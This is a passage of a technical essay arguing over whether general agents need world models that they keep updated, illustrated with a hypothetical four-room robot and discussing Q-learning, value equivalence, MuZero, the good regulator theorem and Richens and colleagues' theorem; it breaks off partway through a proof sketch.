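# Continual world modelling for arbitrary goals as a requirement for general intelligence

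## The requirement and the terms it uses

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program that operates a web browser. Many researchers hold that a generally intelligent agent must have a world model and be able to use it for whatever goal comes next. The idea has a long history in psychology. Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recount in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, arguing in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that simply sense and act. Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to refute Brooks's view in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Some builders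 of AI agents now work on the assumption that world models are required. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate software environments, calls world modelling a crucial missing piece on the way to general agents.

The requirement has three parts. An agent needs a world model to be competent at many goals. That model must be separate from the goals it serves, so that the agent does not have to relearn the world for each new goal. And the agent must keep the model up to date for as long as the agent is in use, which researchers call continual learning. One part can hold without another, although people often assert all three together. For example, a chess program that searches ahead relies on a perfect model of its game and never has to revise it.

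### A robot in four rooms

A hypothetical robot works in a building with four rooms connected by doors in a ring: the lobby, the dock room, the storeroom and the workshop. Its engineers have rewarded it only for reaching its charging dock. One morning a worker asks it to fetch a parcel from the storeroom. A week later someone locks the door between the dock room and the storeroom.

The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. The robot's *state* is the room it is in, and its *actions* are the doors it can take. A *transition probability*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If every door is open, these probabilities are all 1 or 0. If a door jams one time in ten, the chance of reaching the next room through it is 0.9. States, actions and transition probabilities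 together make up a *controlled Markov process*, which describes the building without specifying a goal. In formal work such as that of Richens and colleagues, a world model is an approximation of these probabilities with a limit on its error. The *reward* is defined separately, and here it is 1 for entering the dock room and 0 for any other move.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so the same robot can be sent to the dock on Monday and the storeroom on Tuesday. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid h, g)$, where $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far and $g$ is the task. The engineers of the four-room robot used a narrower method, single-task policy learning, and trained a policy to maximise one fixed reward.

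They could have gone about it in either of two ways. Both aim at the *value* of each move, meaning the reward it brings plus the value of the best that can follow, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. *Model-free learning* never estimates $P$. After each move the learner compares the value it had stored with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the place it reached, and shifts the stored number part of the way towards that. *Model-based learning* estimates $P$ and $R$ themselves. A *planner*, the part of an agent that searches for actions by combining a world model with a goal, then works out the values when the agent has to choose. With a discount of 0.9, and counting a trip as over once the robot reaches its goal, the four moves open to it in the lobby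 and the workshop have these values:

| Move | Goal: dock | Goal: storeroom | Goal: storeroom, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to dock room | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Lobby to workshop | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Workshop to lobby | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Workshop to storeroom | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A model-free robot has learned only the dock column. In the workshop, one door away from the parcel, its stored value is 0.9 for both doors, so it has no basis for choosing between them. In the lobby, it heads for the dock. It can learn the storeroom column only by making rewarded trips to the storeroom. A model-based robot has stored where each door leads, so its planner can compute that column before the robot moves.

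The parcel therefore tests two parts of the requirement together: whether the robot has learned anything about the building beyond the way to its dock, and whether it can use that knowledge for a goal it was never rewarded for reaching. The locked door tests whether the robot updates its model. Locking the door changed one transition probability from 1 to 0, which also changed the value of a move made one room earlier. If the engineers froze the model after training, the planner will still compute 0.9 for both routes out of the lobby, and the robot may push at the same locked door every day. If the robot corrects that probability, the planner will send it through the workshop on the next trip.

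Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in mazes, modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat experiments. To test a new goal, they let an agent wander through a maze, then placed it repeatedly at a spot that now held a reward, and checked whether it took the shortest route from the maze's start on its first try. To test a changed world, they put a barrier across a route the agent had learned and let the agent meet it only from the neighbouring square. Model-free learning fails both tests and model-based learning passes both. The methods differ in kind, since no choice of parameters let a failing method pass.

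They also tried an intermediate method. The *successor representation* stores, for each place, how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other place. It contains no rewards, and the agent that used it found the new goal at once. But the agent kept heading for the barrier, because its expectations still reflected the old layout and only new walks along the whole route would correct them. So an agent's knowledge can be separate from its goals and still be hard to update.

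The example favours planning because four rooms are easy to model. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) describe the usual trade-off in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. Model-free methods need a lot of experience and must relearn when the environment changes. Model-based methods need less experience but more computation, and their errors accumulate when the model is inaccurate, especially when there are many states.

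### Three readings of "requires a world model"

If the robot fetches the parcel and gets round the locked door, its behaviour alone does not show how it works internally, and the phrase "requires a world model" can be read in at least three ways.

On the *as-if reading*, the agent behaves as though it had a world model. By Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs about the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit such beliefs even to a policy that picks actions at random. An as-if result is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything true about its surroundings.

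On the *information reading*, the policy contains the model in the sense that someone could work out the transition probabilities by giving the agent enough goals and watching its choices. For example, the robot's program could be one enormous list that gives the door to take for every room and every goal, including goals with several steps. No entry records where a door leads, but an outsider could still reconstruct the floor plan from the list. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this type for agents that are competent at enough multi-step goals. They note that the proof shows the model is in the policy but leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

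On the *component reading*, a distinct part of the agent holds the model, and one could inspect that part, correct it or hand it to another planner. This is modularity, the organisation of a system into parts that can change without the rest changing. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks for a world model that exchanges information with the rest of the agent only through a defined interface, and does not accept proofs of behavioural equivalence as a substitute. The essay *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* adds a planning module and a representation of the agent's values, and looks for a *selection theorem*, a proof that any agent which performs well enough must have that structure. A lookup table could reproduce any policy that performs well without having the structure, so the essay caps the length of the agent's description. A table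 needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it grows exponentially with time, and an agent under the cap has to produce the same behaviour with something more compact.

Evidence for one reading does not necessarily support another. The list of doors contains the information but has no component. Conversely, Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned its world well but plan so badly that nobody could recover the knowledge from its choices. A commenter on Wentworth's post considers an agent that keeps modelling and planning separate and does both by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. The commenter then sketches a second agent that arrives at the same plan in the limit but mixes the two processes and never stores an overall model anywhere. The second agent needs more computation. If the sketch is sound, good performance alone does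 not require an agent to separate modelling from planning, though a limit on computing power might.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "model". Li and colleagues test whether a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the state of the world from a neural network's internal activity when no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. A program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table has no world model by this test, however accurate it is. But their criteria concern only the present state. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own position on a floor plan could meet them without being able to predict what any action will do, so it would have no world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use.

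Engineers build systems based on more than one of these readings. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which simulate possible futures step by step, from implicit ones, which store knowledge of the world in a network's learned representations. Zhu argues that one network trained on prediction can serve as both world model and policy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tries both a separate world model and one merged with the agent, and cites a 2025 proof that world models are necessary for general agents. If the proof requires only that a policy contain information about the world, it gives no reason to prefer either design.

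### What "general" means

How much an agent needs to know depends on how varied its tasks are. *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end without any knowledge of the maze. The requirement concerns general agents, so it matters how "general" is defined.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known one after surveying some 70 informal definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

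$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Simpler environments count for more. The measure expresses goals as rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, just as with animals. It scores success, but an agent can do well only by finding out which environment it is in. The earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* stresses that the agent must learn and adapt. Nobody can run the full test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

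In 2019, François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that emphasises learning over success: how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. By this standard, a robot that masters the storeroom run after two errands scores higher than one that needs two thousand, and a robot shipped with the floor plan in memory gets less credit for finding its way.

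In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) present their attempt to build a system that can perform what they call "work on command", which means responding immediately to a new order. In their example, a machine on an assembly line is told to stop making X at once and start making Y. It is given a specification of Y, most of its old tools, a few new ones and a list of defects to avoid. Such a system must accept changes to its task or surroundings at any time, respect constraints as well as goals, and draw on what it learned in earlier tasks with little effort. They equate generality of intelligence with the degree to which a system can do this. Their proposed system computes a plan by combining causal knowledge that isn't specific to any task with its current goals and constraints, and computes it again whenever the knowledge, goals or constraints change.

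They conclude that a "deployed regression model", their term for a trained neural network in use, cannot qualify. Training fixes its weights, so it multiplies every later input by the same matrices, however many unfamiliar inputs arrive. When the task or the surroundings change significantly, someone has to pay for retraining and downtime. The premise about weights is right for most deployed networks, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. A policy in Zhu's sense takes the whole history of interaction as input, and past transitions help to identify how the present environment works. A network with frozen weights can therefore respond to a locked door if the failed attempt is still in its input. Experiments would have to show whether it responds well and how long the record stays available. Caution is also needed because the definition of work on command already includes task-neutral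 knowledge and constant revision, so anyone who adopts it has accepted most of the requirement. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the requirement is a substantive claim that could turn out to be false.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that generality is the wrong target. They claim that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that people call themselves general because they measure generality by what people can do. Even at chess, ordinary programs play far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest player ever. They also argue that no machine could be good at everything, because no single learning algorithm is best on every problem (the "no free lunch" theorem) and finite resources spread over endless tasks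 leave almost nothing for each.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected to this line of argument in December 2025. In their view, it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true of every physical system, so breadth is a matter of degree. Carlsen's weakness against computers is also poor evidence about breadth, since it concerns how well people play one game, not how many different things they can learn.

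They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as the new goal. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They don't define "useful".

This dispute matters less to the requirement than its tone suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend world models, arguing that an agent that can simulate its world can plan for a task it has never practised. Their case against generality does weaken the requirement if "arbitrary goals" means every goal a computer could represent. But the four-room robot needs much less than that, since it only has to handle errands its engineers never rewarded it for, in a building where people lock doors.

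## What a policy trained for one reward knows about its world

A robot that has learned only the way to its dock still contains some information about its building. Q-learning, a standard form of model-free learning, is a simple way to train such a robot. Watkins and Dayan's *Q-Learning* (1992) describes it as a way for agents to learn to act optimally without building maps of their surroundings.

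### One update in the workshop

The robot keeps a table with one number for each door in each room, its current estimate of that door's value. Suppose it leaves the workshop by the door to the storeroom and receives no reward. The table already gives a value of 1 to the best door out of the storeroom, the one to the dock room. The robot now changes a single entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

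The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and an old entry of 0, the new entry is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45. A second trip raises it to 0.675, and further trips bring it close to 0.9.

The robot has just seen that this door leads to the storeroom, but it does not record this. The calculation used only one fact about the storoom, that its best door is worth 1. The best door out of the lobby is also worth 1, so the robot would have written the same 0.45 if the door had led to the lobby. Both doors out of the workshop therefore end up with the same value, and swapping the rooms behind them would not change any entry.

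An outsider who knew the discount could infer some of the floor plan from the values. The door from the lobby to the workshop has a value of 0.81, so it leads to a room two moves from the dock, which must be the workshop. Each exact value gives one equation about where a move leads. In a building with no chance events, one equation can be enough to identify the room, as it is for this door, but for each door out of the workshop it leaves two candidates, the lobby and the storeroom. In a world with ten states, each move has nine free transition probabilities, and one equation leaves eight of them undetermined.

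Watkins and Dayan prove that the table converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof represents experience as a deck of cards, one for each move, showing the starting state, the action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses each card once and discards it. An agent that kept the cards and replayed them endlessly would find the best actions for the world as it had sampled it. Estimating the transition probabilities and planning with them gives the same result, so Watkins and Dayan see a continuum between Q-learning and model-based methods.

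### Twenty bits about a ten-state world

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that learning the optimal policy for one particular reward gives an observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. Beforehand, the observer knows only the number of states and actions, and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They assume that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and sees the full state, and that the reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states.

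The proof divides the space of possible environments according to which policy is optimal. An agent with $m$ choices in each of $n$ states has $m^n$ possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of that space. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of $m^n$ equal parts, which gives $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits of information, just as learning which of eight equally likely drawers holds a key gives three bits.

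Swapping actions shows that two policies are optimal in equal shares of environments. For example, two policies might differ only in the lobby of a building, where the first leaves by the left door and the second by the right. If the building is changed so that each door leads where the other used to lead, the second policy produces exactly the journeys that the first produced in the original building. So if the first policy was optimal in the original building, the second is optimal in the altered one. Every environment where the first policy is optimal therefore has a partner where the second is optimal. The swap leaves volumes unchanged because it only exchanges coordinates. For policies that differ in several states, the same argument applies with a swap in each of those states.

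Ties between policies could make the division fail, and the robot's building has one because both doors out of the workshop are equally good. But the difference between two policies' total rewards is a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Because this function is not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume, so an environment picked at random has a tie with probability zero. Harwood and colleagues work through the argument for discounted reward, total reward over a fixed number of steps, and average reward.

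With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy contains 10 × 2 = 20 bits, because identifying the best of four actions takes 2 bits per state. The world has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free transition probabilities, since the ten probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. Storing one yes-or-no answer per free probability could take 360 bits, and storing the exact values would take infinitely many.

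Several policies together carry no more information than the sum of what each carries alone, so optimal policies for $k$ rewards carry at most $20k$ bits, and fewer if the rewards are similar. An observer would need at least 18 such policies to collect 360 bits. Those bits would be about which action is best and would not directly measure how likely any outcome is. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover useful transition probabilities from an agent competent only at immediate goals.

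The theorem limits what anyone can infer from an agent's success at one goal, not what the agent has learned. If a robot has a perfect floor plan but only ever drives to its dock, its choices reveal no more than those of a robot with a Q-table. The assumptions are also strict, and Harwood and colleagues leave policies that are random, imperfect or have memory to future work. The uniform prior is unrealistic, because real buildings are much more regular than random tables of probabilities. But $n \log_2 m$ bits are enough to write down the whole policy, so no other prior would let it carry more information.

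### Models that leave out what the reward does not need

If good behaviour for one reward depends on so little of the world, a model that serves only that reward can be incomplete too. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) argues that it should be incomplete, because an agent should use its limited capacity to model what planning requires.

Their definition starts from one step of planning, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and improves it by looking one move ahead:

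$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr]$$

The average is over the actions that policy $\pi$ chooses and the states they lead to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$ if this step gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

A floor plan that wrongly showed both doors out of the workshop leading to the lobby would still be value equivalent to the true plan for the dock values, because the lobby and the storeroom are both worth 1. The equivalence fails once the set also includes the values for reaching the storeroom, because the faulty plan gives 0.81 for a door that is worth 1.

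Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. With $p$ sufficiently different policies and $k$ sufficiently different functions, the transition probabilities have at most $n(nm - pk)$ degrees of freedom left. In the ten-state world, four policies (one for each action) and five functions leave at most 200 of the original 360 degrees of freedom, and ten functions leave none. New functions can come from new rewards or from evaluating many different policies for the same reward, so even a single-reward agent needs a fuller model to compare behaviour unlike its own.

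In their experiments, they collected random moves in small tasks, including a grid maze and a ball-catching game, and used the data to train models of limited capacity. Some models learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and others learned to be value equivalent. In both tasks, agents learned better policies from the value-equivalent models, by the widest margin when capacity was tightest. A model that has to predict everything may use up its capacity on irrelevant details, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the follow-up paper, finds this fault in classical approaches to model learning.

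### What MuZero's model learned

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and computes the next hidden state and the reward. A third computes a value and a policy from any hidden state. MuZero uses all three to search through possible futures before each move.

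Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets over the next five steps. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game, or even contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

This was enough for superhuman play. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had them, in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches lasting ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, longer searches soon stopped helping, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves directly from its policy network.

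He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is accurate for behaviour other than MuZero's own. They trained 30 agents each on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. For a sample of states, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total for every possible short sequence of actions. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents later learned. A model with this fault cannot guide a search to a much better policy, because its predictions don't show that the policy is better.

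He and colleagues then ran the search without guidance from the learned policy. With a perfect simulator in place of the model, this search worked well in Cart Pole. With MuZero's model it did much worse there and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, searching with the model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than searching with the simulator did. They conclude that the policy keeps the search to familiar actions, where the model's errors are smaller. They suspect that the model contributes less as a simulator than as a richer way of representing values and policies.

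*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports results more favourable to the model, at least in board games. Guei and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In Gomoku and small-board Go, the reconstructions followed the real game even when the model ran forward from the opening position, although they became blurred. In three Atari games they stayed close for about five steps, the span used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout blurred or disappeared. Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to visual complexity. Another possible reason is that almost any stone in Go can affect who wins, so a model that predicts the winner has to keep track of nearly all of them. Their training also penalised poor reconstructions, which encouraged the hidden states to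 preserve the picture, whereas ordinary MuZero has no such penalty.

Neither study gave MuZero a new goal. But a new goal usually requires actions that the old policy rarely took, and He and colleagues found the largest errors for those actions. MuZero would also need new reward and value predictions, computed from hidden states that were not required to retain anything irrelevant to the old predictions.

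### Predicting the reward and nothing else

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, go further and do without predictions of the world. They study agents for machine-learning engineering, which write candidate programs, run them and build on the best. Because one run can take hours, some recent agents have a language model predict which of two programs will do better by reasoning about how each would behave, and then run only that one. Lee and colleagues instead train a network to pick the better program directly.

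The main theorem is that a prediction adds no evidence beyond its inputs. Suppose that the first of two programs has a 70% chance of scoring higher, given the task description and both programs' code. A world model that reads the same text, simulates both runs and picks the first program with probability $q$ is right with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is at most 0.7. The best selector that skips the simulation always picks the first program and reaches 0.7. A larger model or more reasoning cannot raise this limit. Only new evidence can, such as the result of training one of the programs on part of the data.

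The theorem is correct, but the ceiling applies to both methods, and a perfect world model would reach it too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can bring a finite system closer to it. Their case against world models therefore rests on the models' prediction errors. If a run has $H$ stages and the model's error at each stage is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in the predicted score can grow to $H\varepsilon$. A model can also rank programs wrongly because it fits irrelevant data in their execution logs. In their example, each log has one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%, but each irrelevant bit is 1 in 10% of A's logs and in 90% of B's. A model that must fit all eleven bits with a single rate estimates 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it always picks B, the worse program. The restriction to a single rate is artificial,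 so the example proves that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

For the experiments they trained ForeCritic, a network with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of programs labelled with the actual winner. On 12,438 other pairs it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, against 54.5% before this training and 53–62% for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5% of the time. They also built it into three existing agents and tested each on ten tasks:

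| Agent | Mean score, original | Mean score, ForeCritic | Mean time, original | Mean time, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

The time savings are large, but the scores are harder to interpret because each agent had one run per task and the mean combines different metrics, including some where lower is better. The accuracy figures also don't show whether an agent should predict rewards or model its world, because ForeCritic had learned from thousands of real outcomes on the same 26 tasks and the general-purpose models had not. A fair comparison would train a world model on the logs of the same runs. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale.

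The argument also holds only if the reward stays fixed, because the best direct selector is best only for the scoring rule that defines the winner. Even a small change to that rule can change which program is best. In their own example, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. A selector trained to pick the likelier winner chooses the second, whose average score is only 0.31. If the engineers decide to maximize the average instead, they can't work out which program to choose from the 51% chance of winning. They could if they had a model that predicted the distribution of each program's scores.

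The theorem still holds for the new question, since some direct selector would be optimal for it too, but the agent still has to find that selector. It can run programs again and collect new labels, much as the robot can learn its way to the storeroom by making rewarded trips there. If it kept the logs of earlier runs, it can instead rescore them by the new rule. Those logs, like Watkins and Dayan's cards, store knowledge of the world separately from any reward. Some researchers hold that one sufficiently rich reward could produce general intelligence, but a benchmark score is a much narrower target. If ForeCritic's users next want the program that needs the least memory, its training labels will not help them find it, because they record only which program won.

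## Why success at many goals implies a world model

A policy can be optimal for one reward and still leave most facts about its world undetermined. Success at more goals narrows the possibilities, because two worlds that require the same behaviour for one goal often require different behaviour for another. Richens and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2025. The best-known earlier attempt came in 1970 from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

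### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that model-building is compulsory, though engineers had treated it as one option among several. They use "regulator" to mean anything that keeps outcomes under control despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower in snow or a hunter firing at a pheasant. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to keep its owner alive efficiently.

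The mathematics is short. A system is in a state $S$, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds with an action $R$, and the state and the action together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. If several regulators reach the minimum entropy, Conant and Ashby prefer the simplest, meaning one that does not randomise needlessly. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action.

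*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always brings about outcome A. In the third, it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to A and one that leads to B. Outcome A then has a probability of 5/6 and B of 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the action that leads to A in the third state, the entropy falls to zero. The general proof likewise relies on the fact that moving probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but the preference for simplicity rules this out.

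So "model" here means only that the state determines the action. A rule that assigns the same action to every state meets this definition. Harwood borrows Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F. Suppose it does this by running a powerful heater at full power, whatever the weather. The outcome never varies, so the entropy is zero, and the thermostat never randomises. It is therefore a good regulator and a "model" of the weather, even though its behaviour carries no information about the weather.

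Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies the state to its output would count as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, add that the proof covers only some good regulators, since needlessly random ones can do just as well. Li and colleagues consider the proof's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Conant and Ashby recognised part of the problem themselves, remarking that "model" has so many definitions that one could seemingly assert almost anything and then make it true by adjusting the definition.

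Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem that does cover every good regulator, because its conclusion is weaker. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update correctly on new information from its sensors. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the thermostat that always runs at full power. The theorem therefore concerns the as-if reading of "world model".

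### An errand that arrives later

Wentworth's repair makes the regulator's job harder by giving it information in two stages. The regulator first receives $X$, which is evidence about the state of the system, and keeps only a summary of it, $M$. It then receives $Y$, which determines the game it has to play, and must act using only $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose the four-room robot tours its building each morning and picks up clues about whether the door between the dock room and the storeroom is locked. It makes a note, forgets the tour and receives its errand in the afternoon. One possible errand is to get from the dock room to the storeroom in as few moves as possible. Going through the door takes one move and the long way round takes three. If the robot tries the door and finds it locked, it needs four moves in total, including the wasted one. If the chance that the door is locked is $q$, trying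 it first takes $1 + 3q$ moves on average, so the robot should try it when $q$ is below 2/3.

For this errand alone, the note needs only one bit, recording whether $q$ is below 2/3. Other errands have different thresholds. For example, if rattling a locked door wakes the night guard, the robot should try the door only when $q$ is small. If the possible errands are so varied that some threshold falls between any two values of $q$, the robot has to write down $q$ itself.

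Wentworth's proof generalises this. If two sets of clues give the same probabilities, the same choices are optimal in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible will not distinguish them. If they give different probabilities and the games are varied enough, the optimal choices differ in at least one game, so an optimal regulator must distinguish them. The summary $M$ therefore corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence, $P(S \mid X)$. The thermostat no longer passes once $Y$ can set the target to 20°C.

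The result depends on strong conditions. The regulator must play every game optimally and store only the minimum needed to do so. A regulator that merely plays well could round $q$ to the nearest tenth, and one with spare memory could keep the raw clues and never work out any probabilities. The proof also assumes the two-stage structure. It shows what must pass through the bottleneck if an agent has one, but not whether a given agent does.

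### The theorem for general agents

Like Wentworth, Richens and colleagues, whose paper also appeared as *General agents need world models*, rely on the variety of tasks. They replace Wentworth's later message with a goal and ask how much an outsider could learn from the agent's choices. They do not assume that the agent plays perfectly or has limited memory.

Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The four-room building qualifies even with one door locked, because the robot can go round the other way, but it would not qualify if it had a shaft that the robot could fall down and never leave.

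The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can form ordered sequences, such as "go to the workshop, then the storeroom, then the dock". A sequence's depth is the number of sub-goals in it, which is three in this example. Sequences can also be joined by "or". For example, "visit the workshop and the storeroom in either order, then return to the dock" combines two sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes either one. The depth of a joined goal is that of its longest sequence.

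The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never randomises. Competence means that for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved by the agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\psi \text{ achieved by } \pi)$$

The failure rate $\delta$ is measured relative to the best possible policy, so the agent is not penalised for failures that even that policy could not avoid. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must succeed at least 60% of the time. The guarantee has to hold only up to the chosen depth, which matters because *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no suboptimal agent without memory can meet a single failure rate below 1 for all goals at every depth.

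Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s,a)$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A perfect agent that handles goals of depth 101 is enough to estimate a transition probability of 0.7 to within 0.065. If the agent is guaranteed to achieve only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.092. Depth makes a larger difference, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires goals of about 4,200 steps even with a perfect agent. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the bound still shrinks towards zero as the depth grows.

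### Ten tries at a sticking door

The proof is a procedure for finding the probability. Suppose the door from the workshop to the storeroom sticks, and the robot gets through on 70% of its tries. An observer wants to find this number but can only give the robot goals and see which way it first moves from the lobby.

The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

- leave the lobby through the dock-room door, then try the sticking door ten times and get through *at most* $k$ times; or
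- leave the lobby through the workshop door, then try the sticking door ten times and get through *more than* $k$ times.

The robot's first move commits it to one of these bets. After that, it only has to return to the workshop after each try, which it can always do because every room can be reached from every other. The outcome of the bet then depends only on how the door behaves.

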